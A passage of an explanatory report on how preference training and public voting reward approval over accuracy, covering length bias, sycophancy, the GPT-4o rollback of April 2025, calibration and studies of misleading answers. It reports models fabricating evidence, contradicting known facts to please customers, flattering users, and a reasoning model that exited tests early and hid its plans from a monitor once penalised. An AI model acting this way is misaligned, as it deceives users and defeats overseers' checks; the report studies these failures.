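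Cautious answers contained fewer errors partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from the error rates above. A developer who rewarded caution in general could easily end up with a model that gives shorter answers and refuses more often.

Checking facts takes time that raters may not have. Workers in the study earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median worker made more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent under three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers. Impressions of overall quality also affected judgements of fact. Workers sometimes saw an answer to a different prompt, included to test their attention. They marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though they had been told to judge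 facts regardless of the request.

Other workers scored answers from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. In a regression on those scores, refusing a reasonable request lowered them the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Scores also rose with perceived assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Hosking and colleagues caution that assertiveness may not be the cause, since people may also perceive a good answer as more assertive.

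### Length, lists and familiar wording

In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, both people and simulated annotators strongly preferred longer answers and answers that contained lists. A longer answer may be better because it explains more, but a reward model may learn to reward the length itself.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. After preference training on WebGPT, a set of human judgements of long answers to open questions, the model's average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the overall gain in reward remained. The rest came from the shift towards longer answers. On technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit, 53% of the gain remained.

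The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the real reward model was used. Length can't explain the whole result, though the judges may have favoured it. When the researchers instead chose the longest of eight drafts from the starting model, the answers were even longer than those from training with the formula, but the judges preferred them only 48% of the time. Training with the formula must have changed something besides length, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive.

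The problem began in the reward model, which predicted raters' choices correctly 61.5% of the time on WebGPT. When Singhal and colleagues rebalanced the training pairs so that longer answers no longer won more often, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. The reward model had apparently learned mostly to score longer answers higher.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested five such habits separately. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more sycophantic or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs of answers per habit, then gave the pairs to four public reward models and to three language models acting as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Overall, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority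 39.4% of the time.

Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists. People liked lists too, which may be sensible if a list makes an answer easier to follow. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters chose an answer with a list over one without 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon over one without 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn a shortcut from small imbalances like these and apply it more consistently than the raters did.

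For sycophancy, the largest gap was between people and language models used as judges. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the language models roughly 75–85% of the time. With a hundred pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Reward models chose flattery about as often as people did, but often in different pairs. Much preference data now comes from language models, so a developer who replaces human raters with model judges to avoid human bias may make sycophancy worse.

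Raters may also favour text simply because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested this with 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The researchers measured how typical each answer was by the probability a base model gave its tokens, then fitted this formula to the helpfulness ratings:

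reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the base model) + a noise term

A positive α means that raters favour typical wording even when answers are equally correct. The fitted value was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. The study matched answers only on correctness, and typical wording may also be clearer, so part of α could reflect a legitimate preference for readable prose.

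Even a small preference for typical text can narrow what a model writes. *Verbalized Sampling* substitutes the formula into the equation for the tuned model. In the notation used earlier, tuning raises the starting probabilities of equally useful answers to the power 1 + αβ, then rescales them to add up to 1. If α is 0.5 and β is 2, the power is 2. A joke that the starting model told ten times as often as an equally good one would then appear a hundred times as often, so the chat model would keep repeating it even though nobody thought it was better.

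Language models also tend to favour predictable text when they act as judges. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much it favours predictable writing as a judge. Developers therefore can't infer from a model's writing what it will favour as a judge.

### How often reward models favour a mistaken user

To measure the reward gaps behind their best-of-N experiment, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 answers to each prompt under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Some prompts included the user's wrong guess, and in others the user challenged the model with "Are you sure?" To score all the answers, the researchers chose three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with no AI feedback. These had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

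All three reward models scored agreement higher than correction on a similar share of prompts, 30–40%, and scored correction higher on most prompts. Best-of-N sampling shifted answers toward whichever scored higher, so the same reward model can make a chat model more sycophantic on one question and less so on another.

The size of that minority is uncertain because the two sets of instructions may have changed more than how much the model agreed. One set told the model to be supportive, which may also have made its answers sound warmer or more confident. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or strength of sentiment, either of which could affect a reward. Some of the questions are also poorly suited to factual correction, such as one about the model's favourite colour, with blue as the suggested answer.

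### What public votes reward

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, has collected far more preferences than most laboratory studies. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, estimating one strength for each chat model rather than a reward for each answer. The ranking measures what visitors like, which may or may not include accuracy.

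In 2024 the site's operators introduced style control to separate a model's content from its presentation. They added differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages to the formula:

log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + weighted differences in style

The votes determine the strengths and the style weights together. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a log odds of 0.41, but writes longer answers. If the fitted weights attribute 0.30 of that to the extra length, the difference in strength is 0.11, and A would be expected to win about 53% of contests between answers of equal length. The operators found that length mattered far more than the other style features.

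Style control doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may underrate a model whose answers are longer because they explain more. It also doesn't adjust for flattery or enthusiasm, so any votes they win still count towards a model's strength.

In April 2025, Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick set off a public dispute over the limits of the Chatbot Arena ranking. Meta advertised a score of 1417, enough for second place, but that score came from an "experimental chat version" that the public could not download. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version had been customised for human preference. They tightened their rules and published more than 2,000 of the version's contests, in which many of its answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. When they added the version Meta had released, it ranked around 32nd.

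Two models under one name could finish about thirty places apart, so a developer can gain a lot by tuning for votes. Style control lowered the experimental version only to fifth place, which suggests that length and formatting explained little of its success. Voters may have been responding to its tone, or to answers they found more useful. The votes can't show which, or whether the experimental version was less accurate than the one Meta released.

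## What training experiments show about approval and correctness

The votes on Llama 4 Maverick showed which version people preferred, but not whether it was also less accurate. To test this, researchers tune one model for approval and measure both approval and correctness before and after. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Wen, Zhong and colleagues paid people to judge answers that the researchers could already mark as right or wrong (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024).

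### Answers that look right

One of the two tasks used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Each question came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the tests for its problem, and problems had an average of 34 tests.

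Wen and colleagues started with two small models of 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. They trained each to imitate good examples, then applied reinforcement learning. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how evaluators checked programs. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 to any other. This reward matched evaluators' verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as the evaluators matched one another (0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

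In the main study, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The readers could consult the passage, and the students could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model they were judging.

| Set-up | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted as right |
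|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning, so the evaluators became more willing to accept answers that were no better. In the first set-up, their error rate on the passage questions ended up above the roughly 50% that guessing would give. Overall approval there rose by only 6 points. If about half the answers were wrong, the 24-point rise in the false acceptance rate should have added about 12 points, so the evaluators were probably also accepting fewer right answers.

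*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes ordinary over-optimisation, in which people's own judgements of the answers stop improving or get worse. This makes it easier to notice than the problem in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where the people reading the answers thought the model had improved.

Before tuning, flaws in the model's arguments often exposed its wrong answers. It might argue for one option and finish by defending the other, or offer irrelevant evidence. The tuned model argued consistently for its choice and fabricated more convincing evidence. In one case it invented economic statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. This doesn't require an intention to mislead, because training made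 the kinds of argument that scored well more likely.

The tuned programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untuned model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer layout made its mistake easier to find.

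To test whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded only the right option, or only a program that passed every test. Correctness improved while approval rose slightly or even fell, so a model can evidently become more accurate without people noticing. The acceptance of wrong answers also rose much less than before. On the passage questions, this reward did not depend on the model's arguments, and evaluators often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure".

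The evaluators had three minutes, but a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about fifteen minutes to read. Even before tuning, they made mistakes on more than 40% of answers, so the experiment shows what happens when judges have too little time to check. The programmers had a better chance to check, spending about nine minutes on each program. After tuning, they spent slightly longer and wrote more tests, but still made more errors. Error rates rose for nine of the ten programmers, so it's unlikely that one or two careless students produced the result. However, Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time allowed, so we can't tell how much of the effect would remain with an hour per program.

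### What the model could have known

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more serious problem in the training code, which had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before passing it to the model. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story.

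If a model answers correctly in the 13% of cases where the shortened story allows it and guesses between the two options in the rest, its accuracy is 13% plus half of 87%, or 56.5%. The model started at about 52%, so unless the options themselves held clues, training could raise its accuracy by only about 4.5 points. The reward model couldn't have detected that gain anyway, so training could improve almost nothing but persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the tuned model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

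They then repaired the set-up that used general human preferences. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can take in a whole story, gave the reward model the story too, and had the model reason before choosing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. (The training curves in their appendix run from 36% to 70%.) When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The repaired run suggests that a reward learned from preferences can teach correctness if the reward model has the evidence, but this was only one set-up, and nobody repeated the human evaluation.

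In the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers reply that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates a person with no time to read it. The second point fairly describes a hurried rater. But a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to withhold the story from the model that has to give them, and the original paper presented its methods as standard practice.

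The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs regardless of the reward. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programming. They also accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They object to using the experiment to estimate how strong that incentive is in ordinary training. The passage questions can't support such an estimate, because a model without the story had no better answer to hold back.

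### When the model has the facts

The shopping experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids that difficulty. The researchers gave an assistant a table of facts about three products and had it help a customer who could see only the prices. The customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers varied the table's information on whether the cheapest product had it. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after preference training that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction.

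| What the table said about the feature | Assistant claimed it was there, before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After tuning, more than 80% of replies earned the top satisfaction rating. In the bottom row, the model contradicted the correct information in its prompt two-thirds of the time.

Liang and colleagues also wanted to know whether tuning had confused the model about the facts. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the feature and took the probability it gave each option as a measure of belief. They then calculated

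indifference to truth = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is 0 if the model's claims always match its beliefs or always reverse them, as a consistent liar's would, and 1 if the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after tuning. Liang and colleagues conclude that tuning weakened the link between the model's claims and its beliefs but changed the beliefs much less. If so, the correct answer was still available under another wording, so this is both an approval gap and an elicitation gap.

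Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression, typically by something like praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. It already led to worse purchases before tuning, and the estimated loss per instance nearly doubled afterwards, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale.

The results were weaker outside the shop. On 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, four forms of misleading language, including paltering and empty rhetoric, became 8 to 10 points more common. On political questions the increases were 4 to 10 points. A language model did the counting in both cases, and when the researchers asked people to label a sample, they agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance. The shopping figures are more reliable because each claim could be checked against the table. But a sales role is especially likely to produce this failure,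 and a reward for satisfaction alone is cruder than the mixture of signals used to train current commercial models.

### Confidence before and after tuning

Tuning can also affect how sure a model is. A model is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, and likewise at every other level. To measure departures from this, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence and calculate

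calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A model that is 90% sure of every answer and right on 70% of them has an error of 0.20.

Base models tend to be well calibrated, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could predict text better by moving some probability to other answers, so training on text prediction tends to remove the mismatch. The explanation assumes that the model can estimate well how likely it is to give each answer before it writes the first word. That is plausible for a question such as the capital of France, but less so for a long calculation.

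Training for a reward doesn't push a model to stay calibrated, even if the reward is perfectly accurate. Suppose a calibrated model is asked who reached the South Pole first, and it says Amundsen 70% of the time and Scott 30%. Over many questions of this kind, it is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If it always gave its most likely answer, it would be right 70% of the time. A reward for correctness therefore pushes it to say Amundsen every time. This improves accuracy, but the model now answers as if it were certain when only 70% confidence is justified.

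In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model's calibration error on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same pattern when they compared the base and post-trained versions of six newer open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Average accuracy on MMLU rose from 68% to 72%, but average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the question in the usual chat format increased the error to 0.22. The final error ranged from 0.11 for the largest Llama to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma.

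That comparison covers all the training after text prediction, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training. Nakkiran and colleagues came closer by testing three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The base version and a version trained on example answers were both reasonably well calibrated, but the version further trained with direct preference optimisation was clearly overconfident. This is one small model, but its calibration worsened at the stage that introduces human or simulated preferences.

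Raters may directly encourage overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues in which reward models favoured confident answers whether or not they were correct, much as the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed errors in authoritative ones. The way developers score models also encourages guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

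Most users never see a model's probabilities, but they can ask how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models how sure they were of each of the four options in turn, only one of which was correct. In the chat format, the post-trained models' percentages had an average calibration error of 0.61. A model that replied "90%" to every option would score 0.65. The base models also did poorly, with an average error of 0.39, but they were somewhat better at telling the options apart.

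The models also gave higher ratings to answers that appeared as their own. Moving the same answer from the assistant's side of the conversation to the user's lowered the stated percentage by 18 points on average. This improved calibration, so a user who wants a frank estimate may do better to paste the answer into a new message and ask about it there. The experiment presented the user's answers only for checking, without pressure such as "I'm pretty sure it was Robert Scott," so the models' lower trust in those answers is not evidence against sycophancy.

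### What checkable rewards change

When answers are checked automatically, their appeal to a judge no longer affects the reward, so models can't exploit it as the tuned models in these experiments did. A professional-looking program that fails a test earns no reward, and neither does a wrong total with a fluent explanation. By the covariance rule, tuning can then increase agreement or confident wording only where these happen to go with correct answers. This is why the approval gap narrows most in mathematics and programming.

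In the programming runs by Wen and colleagues, whether training improved correctness depended on how thorough the tests were. Both rewards were automatic and used APPS problems. When the reward used only the two simplest tests, correctness barely changed and evaluators accepted more wrong programs, but correctness improved when it used all the tests. A weak test is another proxy for correctness, and a model can learn to satisfy it without solving the problem. The tuned model's programs also passed tests that evaluators wrote later, because those tests resembled the easy ones used in training.

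Reasoning models, which developers train at length on checkable problems, can find cruder ways to pass. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that was trained on programming tasks and learned to end a program early with a code that signalled success, or to make the testing software skip its tests. The model often wrote out its plan, so a second model that read its reasoning could catch the cheating. When the researchers penalised such plans, the model kept cheating on the tests but learned to leave the plans out of its reasoning.

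Mathematical answers can also be hard to check. The same value may appear as a fraction, a decimal or an unsimplified expression, so a program that compares text will reject some correct answers. *CALIBER* (2026), a method for training models to state their confidence, first checks answers with rules and symbolic algebra, then uses a language model for the remaining cases. Part of its "checkable" reward therefore depends on a model's judgment, although this task is much narrower than deciding which of two essays is better.

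*CALIBER* also addresses a problem created by rewarding only correctness. The model estimates its confidence before it starts reasoning and again when it has finished, and each estimate earns its own reward alongside the reward for a correct answer. The training compares the early estimate with results across a group of attempts and the late one with the result of the particular answer. A standard way to reward honest confidence is to subtract the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.30 for always claiming certainty and 0.21 for always saying 70%, which is the lowest penalty any single figure can give. The model can then keep giving its best answer without having to exaggerate how sure it is.

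Reasoning before replying can help a model flatter the user as well as answer correctly. Liang and colleagues told several chat models to think step by step and compared their replies with ordinary ones. Empty rhetoric and paltering became more common, rising by 20.9 and 11.5 points in GPT-4o-mini, for example. Vague qualifiers became rarer in most models, and unsupported claims rose in some and fell in others. Most of these models had not had long training on checkable rewards, so the result is a reason for caution about reasoning itself but doesn't show how that training affects sycophancy.

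### Whether models hold better answers than they give

If a model already has a better answer than the one it gives, a different wording might bring it out. The simplest evidence that models have such answers comes from asking the same question many times. Nakkiran and colleagues gave base models school mathematics problems, let them reason step by step, and drew 50 answers to each problem. The most common answer was almost always right, even though a considerable share of the attempts disagreed with it. If a model reaches the right total in 60% of attempts and its errors are scattered over many different totals, the right total will nearly always be the most common, so it can be picked out without knowing the answer in advance.

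Voting among sampled answers works because their errors differ. If a model answers Scott 70% of the time once the user has suggested him, Scott will almost certainly win a vote among 50 answers. To avoid this, the user would have to remove the guess from the prompt and ask again.

Other researchers have looked for knowledge inside the network by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues found that information about correctness is concentrated in the tokens that contain the exact answer, and that probes that use those tokens detect errors much better than earlier probes did. In some cases a model consistently gave a wrong answer although its activations appeared to encode the right one. But a probe trained on one kind of question often failed on another,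 so the researchers had not found a general signal for truth.

Gekhman and colleagues defined the idea precisely in *Inside-Out* (2025). For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers and paired each correct answer with each incorrect one. A model's knowledge of the question is the share of pairs in which a given score ranks the correct answer higher. Two correct answers and five incorrect ones make ten pairs, so seven correct rankings would give 0.7. External knowledge uses scores that anyone can calculate from the model's output probabilities, and internal knowledge uses a probe. Across three open models, internal knowledge was on average 40% higher in relative terms, as in a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. For some questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 draws.

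The usual objection is that a probe may detect something the model can't use. The researchers train the probe on answers they have already marked as right or wrong, so some of the ability to tell them apart may come from the probe rather than the model. The probe may also rely on a feature that only correlates with correctness, such as how familiar a name is. And recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. Gekhman and colleagues' comparison shows that the activations contain evidence that a probe can use to identify the right answer, but not that urging the model to try harder would make it give that answer.

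Preference training may also produce errors that probes miss. Wen and colleagues tested a probing method that had been almost perfect at spotting deliberately planted flaws in another model's programs, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their own tuned model. One possible reason is that the model had no internal sign of the errors, because training had taught it to write programs that pass easy tests without teaching it which of them were wrong.

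The shopping assistant is a clearer case of an answer held back, because its prompt contained the right information and a multiple-choice question could still bring it out. When a model must recall a fact from training and the fact doesn't appear in 1,000 sampled answers, asking again is no practical help. A user would need a wording that makes the right answer much more likely, and a probe can't show whether such a wording exists.

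## What happened in deployed chatbots

In late April 2025, many people noticed that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them and agree with them far too readily. OpenAI had just updated GPT-4o, the default model in a product with 500 million weekly users. The company withdrew the update within days and published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. Together they describe in unusual detail how a sycophantic model reached the public, though OpenAI is the only source for this account.

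### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers keep training a chat model after its first release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. To make an update, OpenAI tests many small changes to post-training separately, then combines them in a single model. The changes in the April update were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. OpenAI had reason to think this signal would help, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

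The new model did well on offline tests, which are fixed sets of prompts covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

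The company therefore had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease. It released the model because the trial users had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The company concluded that its A/B test lacked the signals needed to detect the problem. The test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it measured much the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had encouraged.

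The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. As well as flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

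### Which explanations anyone has tested

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, it gave an early assessment that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect.

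The tuning formula shows how such a shift could happen. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 1 point above agreement, while the thumbs signal scores agreement 2 points above corrections. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the combined reward favours correction by 0.4. At a β of 1, a model that starts by agreeing with a false belief 30% of the time then ends at 22%. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the combined reward favours agreement by 0.2, and the model ends at 34%. Neither signal has changed, only the balance between them. (These weights are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.)

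Answers became balanced again after the rollback, which is good evidence that something in the update was responsible. But OpenAI introduced and removed the changes together, so the rollback can't separate their effects. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to train the same model again without that signal and compare the two versions' sycophancy. OpenAI reports no such comparison in either statement. The earlier tests of individual changes don't show which one was responsible, because they didn't measure sycophancy. Outside researchers can test the released model, but they can't rerun its training.

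MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* mentions a rival explanation, that the behaviour may have come from a change in the system prompt documented by the writers Simon Willison and Ethan Mollick. OpenAI's Sunday-night fix suggests that instructions could reduce the behaviour, but the fix could have worked without reversing the original cause.

Shapira and colleagues say OpenAI's account fits their theory, but that the existing evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy is mostly observational. Their own experiments used public reward models, so the results support the mechanism but don't show that it operated in ChatGPT. The incident shows that a sycophantic model can pass a major developer's tests and reach a huge number of users. Our knowledge of how much the thumbs signal contributed rests on OpenAI's own diagnosis.

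### How sycophantic newer models are

OpenAI had a sycophancy test by the time it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It claimed significant advances in "minimizing sycophancy", and its figures supported the claim. On a fixed set of prompts that might provoke a bad response, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard version. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These are relative reductions, so a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 30% to about 9%.

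Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports rates from ordinary use. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the conversations on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

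The grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the sample, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Typical failures included agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and reading romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user wanted to see it.

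Claude's sycophancy rate was also higher when users pushed back, at 18% compared with 9% when they didn't. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. At those rates, the extra pushback would raise sycophancy by only about half a percentage point, so it can't explain most of the difference between relationships and other topics. Users' one-sided accounts may matter more, as Anthropic also suggests.

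Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial relationship conversations for training. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and it improved on other topics too. These results came from a stress test in which the new model continued real conversations where older models had been sycophantic. Choosing those conversations may exaggerate the improvement, because some of the older models' failures were probably chance results that they wouldn't have repeated. The cause of the improvement is also uncertain, as was the cause of GPT-4o's problems. Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data because many things changed between the two models.

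The developers' figures don't show whether ChatGPT or Claude is more sycophantic. OpenAI's 0.052 is a score on prompts chosen to provoke bad answers, while Anthropic's 9% is a share of real conversations about personal decisions. Counting by conversation can also give a higher rate than counting by reply. If every reply had a 2% chance of being sycophantic, about 10% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one sycophantic reply. Each company also decides what counts as sycophancy, and Anthropic used one of its own models as the grader.

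Even one company's results may not be comparable over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the company's policies, graders and datasets change, so readers generally shouldn't compare the card's safety scores with those in earlier cards. Broader safety claims can't replace measurements of sycophancy. Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model yet on an automated audit of its behaviour, but a model could improve on such an audit overall without becoming less flattering. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations after an update on mental and emotional distress. The problems it covers overlap with the harms of the April update, but the result doesn't measure sycophancy.

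### An outside measurement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from several developers on the same prompts. They studied what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this while contradicting what the user literally said, as when it replies "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

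The prompts included 3,027 requests for advice and 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Another 2,000 were posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. The community had ruled against the poster in all of them. In one case reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

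On average, the models affirmed the user in 51% of the Reddit cases and 47% of the harmful ones. On the advice questions, they did so 48% more often than people, whose rate was 39%. Cheng and colleagues report an overall figure of 49% more often than humans. This probably means percentage points, since 49 is the average of the three figures and a relative increase over the Reddit baseline of zero is undefined. If the 48% is also in percentage points, the models affirmed the user in about 87% of the advice replies included in the count.

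However, the rate excludes most replies, because it counts only those that explicitly affirmed the user's action or explicitly declined to. For the median model, that was 885 of the 3,027 replies to advice requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 replies to prompts about harmful acts. The 47% rate for harmful acts therefore means that about a tenth of all replies to those prompts explicitly affirmed the act. Cheng and colleagues argue in their 2025 preprint that this definition is conservative, because a reply that offers suggestions without questioning the user's story can also amount to approval. They report that the findings held when they included such implicit affirmation.

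The Reddit figure also needs a comparison. A model that tossed a coin would side with the author about half the time, so 51% alone isn't enough to tell whether the models were flattering authors or judging poorly. Models that judged poorly would also condemn many authors whom the community had cleared, which flatterers would rarely do. The study covers GPT-4o and other models from the same period, and newer models may behave differently.

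### What users do with agreeable answers

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of a model, both set up by the researchers. The sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

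The table shows how much the agreeable replies changed participants' answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical replies.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
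| Willingness to use the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

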